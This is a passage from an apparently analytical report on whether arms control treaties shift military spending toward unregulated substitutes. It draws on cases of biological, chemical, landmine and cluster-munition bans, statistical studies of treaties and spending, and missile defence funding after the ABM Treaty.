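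American intelligence may have made matters worse by using a double agent, after November 1969, to pass on false messages that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Officials stopped the operation in 1971. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas wrote that the messages might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 2014 Leitenberg, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officials, concluded that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both judgements could be right, since the messages could have expanded the anthrax work without affecting that decision. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained contain no mention of the messages, but those papers date only from 1986 to 1992.

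Defensive research is the closest legal alternative to a germ weapon. American spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million in 2001 to several billion dollars a year soon afterwards. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 caused the increase, nearly thirty years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed.

### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture, and several countries went on to build large stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993 and in force since April 1997, also bans making and holding chemical weapons. Its general-purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes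 include industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement.

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which set out what governments must declare and where inspectors look, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed. The schedules originally left out a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret from the 1970s. In 2018 attackers used one of these agents against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add the agents to the strictest schedule, the first time they had changed the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. The agents were already illegal as weapons, but if the ban had covered only listed chemicals, they would have been a lawful substitute for 23 years.

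Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who helped expose the Soviet work in 1992, said that its managers wanted weapons that future inspectors would miss. If so, they were trying to evade a treaty that didn't yet exist. But the work began well before diplomats drew up the treaty's lists of chemicals, so those lists can't have been the reason it began.

Most of the American money for chemical weapons does not seem to have moved to a replacement. The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and started again in 1987, after Congress approved a new generation and ordered the Army to destroy most of the old stock. President George H. W. Bush halted production in 1990 under an agreement with the Soviet Union. A year later he promised to give up chemical weapons even for retaliation once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The end of the Cold War had removed most of the demand before anyone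 signed the convention. By July 2023, when workers destroyed the last American chemical rocket, destroying the stockpile had cost around $40 billion, far more than the production programme, though Congress would have required much of that work without the treaty.

Conventional precision weapons are a possible substitute, because an army that can hit a target accurately has less reason to contaminate the area around it. American spending on them grew in the 1990s, but for other reasons. For instance, the Pentagon developed its main satellite-guided bomb after cloud and smoke had hampered laser-guided ones in the 1991 Gulf War. Bush's promise also relied on forces the United States already had, which could deter a chemical attack in place of chemical weapons, so there was little need to buy replacements.

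The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot-control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. The Pentagon set up a joint programme for non-lethal weapons in the year the convention took effect, but the interest came largely from peacekeeping operations in places like Somalia, where troops had faced hostile crowds. This makes the programme weaker evidence of displacement than the timing suggests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the programme and its partners had spent at least $824 million by 2008, or about $70 million a year. Most of the work was on devices such as heat beams and vehicle barriers.

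The bigger worry was chemicals that make people unconscious or confused. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped one into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding some 800 hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died, nearly all from its effects. Russia could say this was law enforcement, and the convention didn't make clear whether its exception for law enforcement covered such chemicals. Scientists in several countries studied them, but there is no public evidence that spending on them came near the cost of the old arsenals.

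In December 2021 the convention's members voted 85 to 10, with Russia among the opponents, to treat the aerosol use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system as inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision interprets the treaty without amending it, and it covers only aerosols. The long dispute behind it suggests a weakness in the general-purpose criterion, which leaves a gap wherever a permitted purpose is vague. Members took 19 years after the theatre siege to narrow this gap, which would have been enough time for a determined government to build an arsenal.

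Some states have broken the rules. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Ukraine and the United States accuse Russian troops of using riot-control agents to drive soldiers out of trenches, and in November 2024 the organisation that oversees the convention confirmed finding one in samples from the front. Riot-control grenades are cheap and long established, so even widespread use needs little new investment.

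### Landmines

The clearest displacement among these bans took place in a country that never joined the Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 states signed on 3 December 1997. The treaty bans mines that explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines or munitions that a soldier sets off by command. An army can therefore keep much of a minefield's military function by having soldiers set off the munitions.

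President Clinton declined to sign the Ottawa Convention, but said that the United States would join if it could find and field suitable alternatives to antipersonnel mines by 2006. The Pentagon began looking for them in 1997. Congress later funded further work, including the National Research Council's study *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001). The study committee wrote that it "would not have been empanelled were it not for the Ottawa Convention". Officials and their advisers rarely credit a treaty so directly. The committee called most of the existing American mines, which destroyed themselves after a set time, safe and militarily useful. It thought that some of the alternatives the treaty allowed might be less humane.

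The Pentagon spent just over $319 million on alternatives between fiscal years 1999 and 2004, according to Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business* (2005), which draws on budget papers. Spider, a set of munitions linked to an operator's control unit, received $135 million. Another $172 million went to three projects that the Army later merged into the Intelligent Munitions System, and $12 million went to a cancelled artillery shell. Spending averaged about $53 million a year, less than 0.02 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

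Spider, the Army's substitute, was far more expensive than ordinary mines. Since 1960 the United States had bought 7.8 million Claymores, simple mines that a soldier can fire by command, for $122 million, or about $16 each. The Army planned to spend $390 million on 1,620 Spider systems with 186,300 munitions, or roughly $2,100 per munition. Inflation explains part of the difference, and Spider's price includes sensors, radios and control units. Still, the substitute was so expensive that few other armies were likely to follow.

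When one of Spider's tripwires detects someone, the operator decides whether to fire. The National Research Council's committee expected this to reduce accidental deaths among civilians and friendly troops, although relying on an operator created new vulnerabilities. It judged that Spider could match or outperform the old mines by 2006. The designers had planned a "battlefield override switch", a software setting that would let the munitions explode without the operator. Turning it on would make Spider the kind of mine the treaty bans. The committee thought Spider would be better than the old mines even without the switch. The heads of the armed services disagreed, telling Congress in 2001 that an enemy might jam the operator's signals. The committee recommended writing two versions of the software and letting the president choose between them.

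A few lines of code determined whether the money spent on Spider went to a permitted weapon or a banned one, and an outside inspector would have struggled to check that code. By the time the U.S. Army sent Spider to Afghanistan, its budget papers described the weapon as a remotely controlled system with a "man-in-the-loop" that replaced long-lasting antipersonnel mines.

In 1999 the Senate approved a milder agreement than the Ottawa treaty, one that restricts mines without banning them. As a condition, President Clinton had to certify that he would judge alternatives to mines only by their military effectiveness and cost, which left the Pentagon free to develop replacements that broke the Ottawa rules. Three years later, however, Congress told the Army to make its next "intelligent minefield" comply with those rules.

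Planned spending rose even after President George W. Bush abandoned the goal of joining the mine ban treaty in February 2004, so joining can't have been the reason by then. A year later the Pentagon requested $688 million for research and $1.08 billion for production between 2006 and 2011, which per year was over five times the earlier average. However, Bush had promised to stop using mines that don't destroy themselves by 2010, and he might not have made that promise without the worldwide campaign behind the ban. Some of this investment would very likely have come anyway, because the Army wanted better sensors and networks for their own sake and the National Research Council's committee had advised it to borrow technology that other programmes were already paying for.

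These were requests, and at least one later budget line was much smaller. U.S. Army papers for fiscal year 2019 show past and planned spending of $42 million to $86 million a year on developing systems to deny ground to an enemy. Much of the newer work is on anti-vehicle weapons, which the Ottawa Convention does not ban. The XM204, a suitcase-sized weapon that detects an armoured vehicle and attacks it from above, began as a request from American forces in Europe, according to Army Times' *The Army wants reusable networked landmines* (2021). The Army expected to start fielding a fully networked system in 2029.

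The treaty therefore encourages human control of munitions that kill people, but not of munitions that attack vehicles. One of the three projects in the Intelligent Munitions System was a "self-healing" minefield, whose mines would have detected gaps and moved to fill them without an operator. More recently, the Army has looked at using robots to lay and collect obstacles, as Minadeo reports in *Army wants to incorporate autonomy into terrain-shaping missions* (2025).

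Members of the treaty also bought substitutes. Finland, which joined in 2012, planned about €200 million of extra spending on weapons to replace its mines. Britain spent more than $100 million on an American anti-vehicle minelaying system, but it ordered the system in 1996, before the treaty. Members had destroyed more than 37 million mines by the end of 2004, and nobody bought substitutes such as Spider in anything like that number.

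The American military has never stopped wanting mines. In December 2025, while several European countries were leaving the mine ban treaty, the Pentagon lifted its geographic limits on using mines and stopped destroying usable stocks (Department of War, 2025). It kept the rule that mines must self-destruct, and told the services to keep developing alternatives, including systems that a soldier can switch on and off remotely. After nearly thirty years of work on these substitutes, the Pentagon apparently regards them as an addition to its mines rather than a replacement.

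### Cluster munitions and the sensor-fuzed exemption

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Armies value cluster munitions because one shell or bomb can hit many targets, which helps a small force against a larger one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019). Many submunitions fail to explode and can kill civilians for decades afterwards. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in May 2008, bans these weapons but exempts a newer kind.

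The exemption is in Article 2(2)(c), which Britain copied into its own law under the heading *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010). An exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. Each submunition must also be able to "detect and engage a single target object", destroy itself electronically if it finds no target, and deactivate itself electronically if that fails. The submunitions of these sensor-fuzed weapons float or spin down over a battlefield, scan the ground and fire only at something that matches a stored description of a target, such as a tank.

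Each of these submunitions is a simple autonomous weapon by the definition used here, though not all diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons want to count them. The 2008 convention thus makes the ability to choose its own target one of the conditions for such a submunition to be legal. If treaties can push investment towards autonomous functions, sales of sensor-fuzed weapons should have risen after 2008.

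There is little sign that the exemption set off a rush to build the weapons it allowed. Nobody appears to publish annual sales figures, but *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) gives enough dates to sketch the history of three artillery shells that meet the conditions, each with two submunitions. American work on the first, SADARM, began in the 1970s, and the Army stopped buying it in 2000 because of its cost and poor reliability. Sweden and France started work on BONUS in the early 1980s and received their first shells in the early 2000s. Germany began developing SMArt 155 in 1989 and fielded it around 2000. The negotiators fitted the exemption to weapons that already existed, as their predecessors had done with the 1922 cruiser limit, which was followed by a rush to build.

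More than 20,000 SMArt submunitions, enough for 10,000 shells, had left the factory by 2007, the year before the convention. According to Foss in *New serial production of SMArt 155 slated for 2024*, the next production run for the German army was not due until 2024 to 2027, to refill its stocks. A surge in demand from countries giving up ordinary cluster munitions would have led to more production in the years just after 2008. The manufacturer had announced the new run by 2019, so Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 didn't prompt it either, though the war has surely made it more urgent.

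By 2021, nine countries held one of the two European shells. Six of them, Australia, France, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, belong to the convention, while Finland, Greece and the United States do not. More than a hundred countries had joined the convention by then, so very few members chose these exempt shells.

Price is one explanation. In 2002 a SMArt shell would have cost the United States an estimated $50,000 to $60,000 and a BONUS shell $25,000 to $35,000, far more than an ordinary artillery shell. The weapons were also poor substitutes for the older cluster munitions armies had given up. They attack armoured vehicles, whereas the older munitions could also hit infantry, trucks and gun positions. In 2008 most European armies didn't expect to fight large numbers of tanks.

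The largest known export orders after 2008 were for a sensor-fuzed weapon that the convention bans. The American company Textron made a bomb that released 40 small warheads, each with sensors to find its own target. The bomb did not qualify for the convention's exemption because it held too many warheads and each weighed too little. India ordered 512 of these bombs around 2010, and Saudi Arabia ordered 1,300 in 2013 under a contract worth about $641 million. Neither country belongs to the convention. American law encouraged the sales by allowing exports only of cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1 per cent or less, which Textron said its bomb could achieve. So a national rule on reliability probably did more for sales of sensor-fuzed weapons than the treaty's exemption did. Textron stopped making the bomb in 2016, after the American government held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia. The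 company blamed the political climate, which the campaign against cluster munitions had helped to create, so in this case the ban seems to have reduced investment in a weapon with autonomous functions.

The American purchase of BONUS shells also points to the influence of national policy. In June 2008, a few weeks after diplomats agreed the convention, the Pentagon decided that from 2019 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. That made the European shell attractive, and the United States bought more of them in early 2020. The timing of the 2008 decision suggests that the treaty influenced it, which would make these purchases an indirect form of displacement. But the Pentagon bought the shells in 2020 even though it had relaxed the rule in 2017 and let senior commanders approve the use of less reliable weapons, a change recorded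 in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*.

Countries outside the treaty also built sensor-fuzed weapons, which is another reason to doubt that the exemption mattered much. Russia developed its own submunition in the 1980s, and China has produced several, including an artillery shell with two submunitions that would probably qualify for the exemption. Neither country had any legal need for the exemption, but military engineers wanted a cheap way to destroy tanks from a distance, and better sensors had made one possible.

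Some demand for cluster munitions also survived the ban. Russia and the United States were developing new ones in 2023, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2023* (2023). The Pentagon has since signed a deal worth at least $210 million for a new Israeli cluster shell, as Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) notes, and the Army has asked companies to bid to make the shell in the United States. The Israeli deal is worth about two-thirds of what the Pentagon spent on mine alternatives in six years.

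### Demand and substitutes

The four bans differed in how much the armed forces still wanted the weapon and in whether something else could do its job.

| Ban | Did the armed forces still want the weapon? | Was there a close substitute? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, United States | Not much | Nuclear weapons, for deterrence | Gave it up before the treaty |
| Biological, Soviet Union | Its sponsors did | None they preferred | Cheated |
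| Chemical, United States | Not much by 1993 | Existing forces, for deterrence | Destroyed its stocks |
| Antipersonnel mines, United States | Yes | Yes, but an expensive one | Stayed out and paid for replacements |
| Cluster munitions, members | Less than before | Only against vehicles | Mostly gave them up |
| Cluster munitions, United States | Yes | Only against vehicles | Stayed out and bought both kinds |

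Displacement was clearest for mines, where the military still wanted the weapon and engineers could offer something close to it. Where demand had faded, as with chemical weapons, the treaty freed little money and created no urgent need for a replacement. Where demand was strong and the alternatives were poor, states cheated or refused to join. This pattern fits the two-weapon example, but six rows from four treaties can't establish a rule. The first column is also partly guesswork, because it is too easy to assume that a government that gave up a weapon no longer wanted it.

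Clinton made American membership of the Ottawa Convention conditional on finding a replacement for mines. This gave the Pentagon a budget and a deadline, but it also gave officers who opposed the treaty a reason to find each candidate inadequate. Countries that have joined must manage without the weapon whether or not their engineers find a replacement. Displacement may therefore be larger in countries considering a ban than in those that have joined. A study that treated the United States as a comparison country unaffected by the Ottawa Convention would miss this effect.

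## Statistical studies of treaties and military spending

Historians tend to write about treaties that were followed by something memorable, so case histories may exaggerate how often investment moves. Statistical studies cover many agreements over a long period and examine what usually followed. Koubi (1994), in *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements*, went back furthest, using data from 1816 to 1992. She found that agreements limiting the level of arms tended to come when military build-ups were already slowing. These agreements weren't accompanied by lower military spending beyond the short run, but international conflicts became significantly less frequent after them.

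Her thesis, *Arms control agreements*, covers 1816 to 1987 and gives more detail on the timing. Koubi separated "peace" treaties, which control the level and quality of weapons, from "war" treaties, which set humanitarian rules for fighting. Military spending fell shortly before peace treaties and rose shortly before war treaties. Spending stayed restrained for about three years after both kinds of treaty, and then build-ups resumed.

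The result for war treaties weakens the case that limits on weapons caused the restraint. A treaty on the care of wounded soldiers, for example, neither limits weapons nor saves money on them. The pause after war treaties might have occurred because spending that has just risen unusually fast often falls back on its own. But if so, the pause after peace treaties might also have a cause unrelated to the limits.

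### Treaties that arrive during a lull

Koubi's first finding makes her second one hard to interpret. Suppose that a country's military spending always grows for ten years and then stays flat for six, and that governments usually sign treaties halfway through the flat period. On average, spending would stay flat for three years after a treaty and then rise, even if treaties had no effect. The pattern would be the same if the flat periods would have lasted only four years without treaties and the treaties had added two.

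More than half of the fall in the American navy's budget in the early 1920s came before delegates met in Washington, which shows how large the problem can be. Costlow concludes more generally that arms control typically reflects a state's willingness to adjust its weapons rather than creating it.

European agreements on conventional weapons cluster in a similar way. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, counts 37 of them since 1919 and labels each period since then optimistic or pessimistic. Governments made 29 of the 37 in the optimistic periods, which cover only about a third of the years. Some of this clustering is automatic, because the list includes the peace treaties after both world wars. Lippert also labeled the periods in hindsight, so a run of successful agreements may be one reason he considered a period optimistic.

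The return to higher spending after three years could be due to displacement. A navy that can't build battleships needs a few years to design and order something else, so its spending would dip and then recover. But spending would also recover if a new rival appeared or if governments began to ignore the treaty. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using total military spending, because it doesn't show what the new money bought.

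Even the totals for military spending are uncertain. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error could undermine existing findings about military spending. They combine many sources in a new dataset and use a statistical model to estimate the missing values. Koubi's work is worth repeating with these figures, though better totals wouldn't solve the problem of timing.

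Koubi's finding of less conflict after treaties has the same weakness. In her thesis, peace treaties both followed and preceded periods with few serious disputes, so the calm may have led to the treaties. The finding is still mildly reassuring, because one might expect more conflict after treaties if they regularly pushed states into much more dangerous weapons.

### Did the savings go to better weapons or leave the military?

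Craft (2000), in *An analysis of the Washington naval agreements*, comes closest to directly testing displacement. Craft used British, American and Japanese naval spending in the 1920s to compare two ideas from the Cold War. The first was that arms control produces lasting savings when certain prerequisites are met. The second was that it raises defence spending by diverting resources to more advanced and expensive weapons. All three countries saved money after signing, but the savings soon eroded as they developed more advanced weapons. Craft concluded that the evidence supported the second idea.

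This conclusion seems too strong for the United States. The navy regained at most about a tenth of its budget cut during the rest of the decade. Some of the savings may have eroded, but the treaty clearly didn't push American naval spending above its starting point. Craft's explanation also depends on what each navy would have done without the treaty, and Japan had authorised many of its new ships before the conference.

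In 1986 an economist made nearly the opposite complaint about SALT, that it had helped move American resources out of defence altogether. He analysed American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles over about two decades and found no arms race. In his account, the growth of the American welfare system crowded out defence, American nuclear forces stopped responding to Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union took advantage by building more. The SALT agreements appeared to have hastened this by making it easier for non-defence spending to grow faster as a share of national output.

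If he was right, this wasn't displacement, because the money didn't go to an uncontrolled weapon. It resembles the case in the two-weapon example where the treasury takes the saving and spending on b stays at 50. It would also be evidence against Brito and Intriligator's prediction that treaties like SALT lead both sides to spend more.

But SALT probably had little to do with the growth in non-defence spending. The largest saving officials expected from it in the first year, $700 million on missile defence, was less than half of 1 per cent of federal spending outside defence. About five weeks after Nixon signed SALT I, he signed a 20 per cent increase in Social Security pensions. The recession that began in late 1973 then raised unemployment payments and shrank national output, against which the economist measured spending. A statistical study of only two countries and one series of agreements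 can't easily separate the effects of SALT from those of everything else that happened in the 1970s. The United States also added thousands of warheads in those years, so a fall in defence's share of output doesn't rule out a shift towards weapons that SALT didn't limit.

### Which weapons replace which

In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, Horowitz and Narang (2014) asked whether nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are substitutes or complements. The title refers to the belief that countries unable to get nuclear weapons settle for chemical or biological ones. If that were true, blocking a country's nuclear programme might push it towards nerve gas.

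"Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?" (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) uses records of which countries sought or held nuclear, biological and chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000 to estimate how one type affected the chance that a country would start seeking another. Countries that were still seeking one type were generally more likely to seek the others. Countries that acquired nuclear weapons became less interested in the other types, and some were willing to give them up. On this evidence, a treaty that stopped a nuclear programme early might also reduce interest in chemical weapons, but a treaty that made a nuclear power disarm might revive that interest.

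Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, checked Horowitz and Narang's data and found serious errors. They had relied heavily on American government allegations and hadn't defined what counted as seeking a weapon. They recorded Afghanistan as seeking chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, although according to one of their two sources, the Afghan government was highly unlikely to have any such capability. They also mistakenly left the programmes of seven countries out of their statistical file.

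Countries appeared to lose interest in chemical weapons after going nuclear largely because of the method used. A country that already has chemical weapons can't start seeking them, so the method excludes it from that part of the analysis. Most nuclear powers had chemical weapons before nuclear ones, so they couldn't be counted as starting a chemical programme after going nuclear, and their absence appeared in the results as a lack of interest.

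When Poor Toulabi repeated the analysis with his own data, having nuclear weapons no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether a country sought chemical or biological ones. Seeking nuclear weapons had no significant effect either, with one exception that he doesn't discuss. In the simpler of his two models for biological weapons, a country seeking nuclear weapons was about 2.6 times as likely to start a biological programme in a given year, but the link weakened and lost significance once he added other influences. Countries that held chemical weapons were still much more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, so they evidently didn't consider the cheaper weapons sufficient.

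The strongest link was between chemical and biological weapons. In the simpler model, a country seeking chemical weapons was 67 times as likely as others to start seeking biological ones. The number is so large partly because these programmes were rare. For some combinations of weapons, the results depend on four or five countries in a dataset of more than 7,000 yearly observations. A hostile neighbour or an ambitious dictator could also make a country want every weapon it could get, even if the weapons were no more useful together.

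In the same models, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were about 79 per cent less likely than other countries to start a biological programme in a given year. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the figure was 91 per cent, although that treaty took effect only in 1997 and the analysis ends in 2000. Countries with no interest in a weapon are the most likely to join a ban on it, so these percentages probably overstate the treaties' effect. The Soviet programme barely reduces the Biological Weapons Convention figure, because it started long before the Soviet Union joined.

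Poor Toulabi's models test each treaty only against the weapon it covers. A test of displacement would estimate whether joining one treaty made a country more likely to start a programme that the treaty didn't restrict. For example, members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, might have become more likely to seek chemical weapons before those were banned too. His dataset could be used to test this, though with so few programmes the estimate might be very imprecise. The test also wouldn't measure spending, because the dataset counts a small Rhodesian effort to make poisons for assassinations and counterinsurgency as a programme, just as it does the vast Soviet one.

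### Conventional limits and the military balance in Europe

A limit can't displace much investment if it only matches what states already have and intend to keep. Lippert and the defence researcher Jordan Becker studied whether agreements on conventional weapons in Europe changed the balance between rivals. The stronger side accepted a loss of relative strength in seven of the 29 agreements since 1918 that they examined.

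They expected the stronger side to give way if it was short of money, it saw the military balance as dangerously unstable, and it thought the wider world was becoming more peaceful. All three conditions held in four of the seven cases. This makes the timing problem worse, because a government that can no longer afford an arms race would probably have cut its spending even without a treaty.

The other three cases were the 1922 Helsinki agreement between Finland and Soviet Russia, the 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany, and the 2008 ceasefire in Georgia. The theory predicted no change in these cases, but the stronger side gave something up. Lippert and Becker think it did so because the agreements left other parts of its military power untouched. If they are right, leaving some forces uncontrolled helped make these agreements possible, which suggests that closing every gap in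 a treaty could lead some states not to sign. This isn't evidence of displacement, since a state may value forces it already has without buying more.

The results depend on a lot of judgement. For example, Lippert labels the Cold War up to 1986 as a pessimistic period, but scores the Cyprus ceasefire arrangements of 1964 and 1974 as if the outlook were favourable, on the grounds that the Mediterranean was mostly stable. Also, the balance between two states is only a ratio, so it stays the same if both halve their tanks, even though each then has a great deal of money to spend on something else.

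Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, compared 22 agreements to see which kinds last. He used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions that go with an outcome but doesn't estimate each condition's separate effect. The four conditions were rivalry between great powers, national limits on weapons or troops, demilitarised areas, and a role for an outside body in running the agreement. He scored success from 0 to 1, based on how long an agreement lasted, whether states were still carrying it out, and whether and why they had gone to war.

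The eight agreements that set national limits between rival great powers did badly, with an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for the other fourteen. Two of the eight, the settlements after the Second World War and the 1990 treaty on German unification, scored 1, and the other six averaged 0.3. The Washington treaty scored 0.4 and the London naval treaties scored 0.

Lippert offers displacement as one explanation. No agreement can control every aspect of military power, so states may move resources into capabilities that the negotiators didn't cover or hadn't thought of, and great powers have more resources to move. But he also points out that national limits work poorly when alliances change, as happened with the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe after the Warsaw Pact dissolved and several of its members joined NATO. His study measures neither explanation, and an agreement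 could score 1 while its members spent heavily on uncontrolled weapons.

Twenty-two agreements are also very few for testing combinations of four conditions. The agreements for Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine have the same scores on all four, but Lippert counts the first two as complete successes and the third as a complete failure. Something he didn't include must explain the different outcomes.

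### Following the money by technology

None of these studies measured how much states spent on research into each kind of weapon. Koubi and Craft used spending totals, Horowitz and Narang recorded programmes, and Lippert looked at balance and survival. Becker, Benson and colleagues (2025) say in *Disaggregated defense spending* that most other research on defence spending has the same limitation. They break spending down into categories for 35 members of NATO and the European Union, over as many as 51 years. Their data should help show whether savings went to equipment or to soldiers' pay, but a broad equipment category can't separate tanks from drones.

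Inventories are more specific. *Planes, Trains, and Armored Mobiles* (Gannon 2023) lists the weapons that each state owned between 1970 and 2014. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) goes back to 1816 and records when each state adopted 29 technologies, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. The journal version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies, now including ballistic missiles. A researcher could use it to check whether members of a treaty adopted a weapon the treaty did not control sooner than non-members. But Hariri and Wingender record only whether a state used a technology, not how many weapons it bought, and they leave out warships and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which most of the best-known treaties cover.

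Contracts and patents can show investment before a weapon enters service. Draca (2013), in *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, used detailed records of American military contracts to study how procurement affected companies' innovation from 1966 to 2003, a period that includes both SALT agreements. Kotani, Nakajima and colleagues used Japan's secret military patents from 1916 to 1945 to study civilian inventions. Those patents might also show whether Japanese inventors moved from naval guns and armour to torpedoes and aircraft after 1922.

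Patent records show a similar shift under a different restriction. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered more than 11,000 applications kept secret. Firms that received many of these orders moved their patenting away from the affected technologies, and some stopped patenting for a while. They may have kept inventing in the restricted fields without applying for patents, so their research could have shifted less than their patenting did.

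Records of treaties are now good enough to match with such data. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* includes datasets on both agreements and weapons. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses the centre's database to analyse oversight, but not spending, across 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight. This variation could help test whether treaties cause displacement. A state that expects no inspectors can keep the banned weapon and has less need of a substitute, so any displacement should be greater where someone checks compliance.

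No one seems to have published a study that combines treaty records with budget lines, patents or inventories to measure whether treaties shift investment into unregulated weapons. A convincing study would need spending data by weapon type, country and year, for both treaty members and non-members. Before looking at the spending data, the researchers would have to decide which unregulated weapons were close substitutes for the limited one and which were unrelated to it. The invented figures below show how the comparison would work.

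| | Before the treaty | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, close substitute | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Members, unrelated weapon | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Outsiders, close substitute | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Outsiders, unrelated weapon | 20 | 22 | +2 |

Members were cutting back generally, as Koubi's work would lead one to expect, and their spending on the unrelated weapon fell by 5. Among outsiders, spending on the substitute rose by 4 more than spending on the unrelated weapon, presumably because the technology was improving. Without the treaty, members' spending on the substitute should therefore have changed by −5 + 4, a fall of 1. It rose by 2, so displacement is 3. Outsiders' spending on the substitute rose by 6, so comparing the two groups on the substitute alone would suggest that the treaty reduced investment in it by 4.

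This calculation assumes that a general cutback affects both weapons equally, which is doubtful if a military protects its favourite programmes. It would also be wrong if members wanted the substitute more than outsiders did for reasons unrelated to the treaty. One partial remedy is to compare treaties that took effect with similar ones that failed. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. A proposal that collapsed because of an election or an unrelated quarrel would make the best comparison, since the governments involved had the same reasons to negotiate. The comparison should cover spending from the start of talks, to include spending in anticipation of a treaty, and continue for at least a decade, because a missile or a warship takes years to develop.

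A narrower test, which would not require data on countries outside the treaty, is to check whether unusually many weapons are built just within its limits. This should happen if the treaty's terms influence weapon design, as it did with 10,000-ton cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Comparing ship sizes before and after the treaty would give an estimate of how many ships were built to that size because of the limit. It wouldn't show whether navies spent more on cruisers overall, and the method can't be used for a treaty that bans a weapon outright.

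American contracts are public in great detail, but because of secrecy, reliable figures for Soviet spending by type of weapon may never become available. The test could therefore settle whether treaties shifted American investment long before it could do so for the Soviet Union.

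## What states bought after limits ended

If a treaty displaced investment, ending it should send some money back to the weapon it limited, and spending on the substitute should fall or grow more slowly. But limits usually end as rivalry grows, which can hide the effect.

In the two-weapon example, the government that weighs security against cost bought 64.2 units of b under the cap, rather than the 50 it would have bought without the cap. If the cap ends because a rival has become more threatening, and the government now values security 50% more, it buys 75 units of each weapon. Had the cap stayed while the threat grew, the government would have bought about 104 units of b, so ending the cap cut purchases of b by about 29 units. An observer looking at the budget would see only that spending on b rose after the cap ended, and might conclude that the treaty never displaced anything.

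Factories and buying habits also persist after a limit ends. A navy that has spent thirty years designing ships around a missile won't scrap them just because the army can now legally launch the same missile from a truck. Continued growth in a substitute is therefore weak evidence against displacement. A quick return to the old weapon is better evidence of displacement, but it shows only that the limit had been restraining investment in that weapon, not that the money had gone elsewhere in the meantime.

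### Missile defence after 2002

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Congress voted $4.8 billion for missile defence for fiscal year 2001, $7.8 billion for 2002 and $9.4 billion for 2007, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. *US Expenditures on Ballistic Missile Defense Through Fiscal Year 2021*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel (2021), attributes the increase to Bush's withdrawal and his order to start deploying a defence by the end of 2004.

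The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had restricted deployment much more than spending. Congress voted about $58 billion for missile defence between 1985 and 2001, while the treaty was in force. It could do so because the treaty allowed a good deal of research and didn't cover defences against short-range missiles. Annual funding averaged $3.4 billion in those years and $8.2 billion from 2002 to 2016, and inflation accounts for only part of the difference.

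Spending also started to rise too early for the withdrawal to be the whole explanation. It rose by a third in fiscal year 2001, under a budget passed before Bush took office. In the summer of 2001, months before he gave notice of withdrawal, Bush asked for $8.3 billion for 2002, although he had already said he wanted to move beyond the treaty. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official writing for the think tank CSBA, traces the change to August 1998, when North Korea tested a long-range missile. That test and worries about Iraq and Iran led President Clinton to seek changes to the treaty, but he failed to get them. Fear of new missile states explains both the end of the treaty and much of the money. Still, Congress would have struggled to pay for interceptors in Alaska while a treaty forbade them, so the treaty probably held back investment in its last few years.

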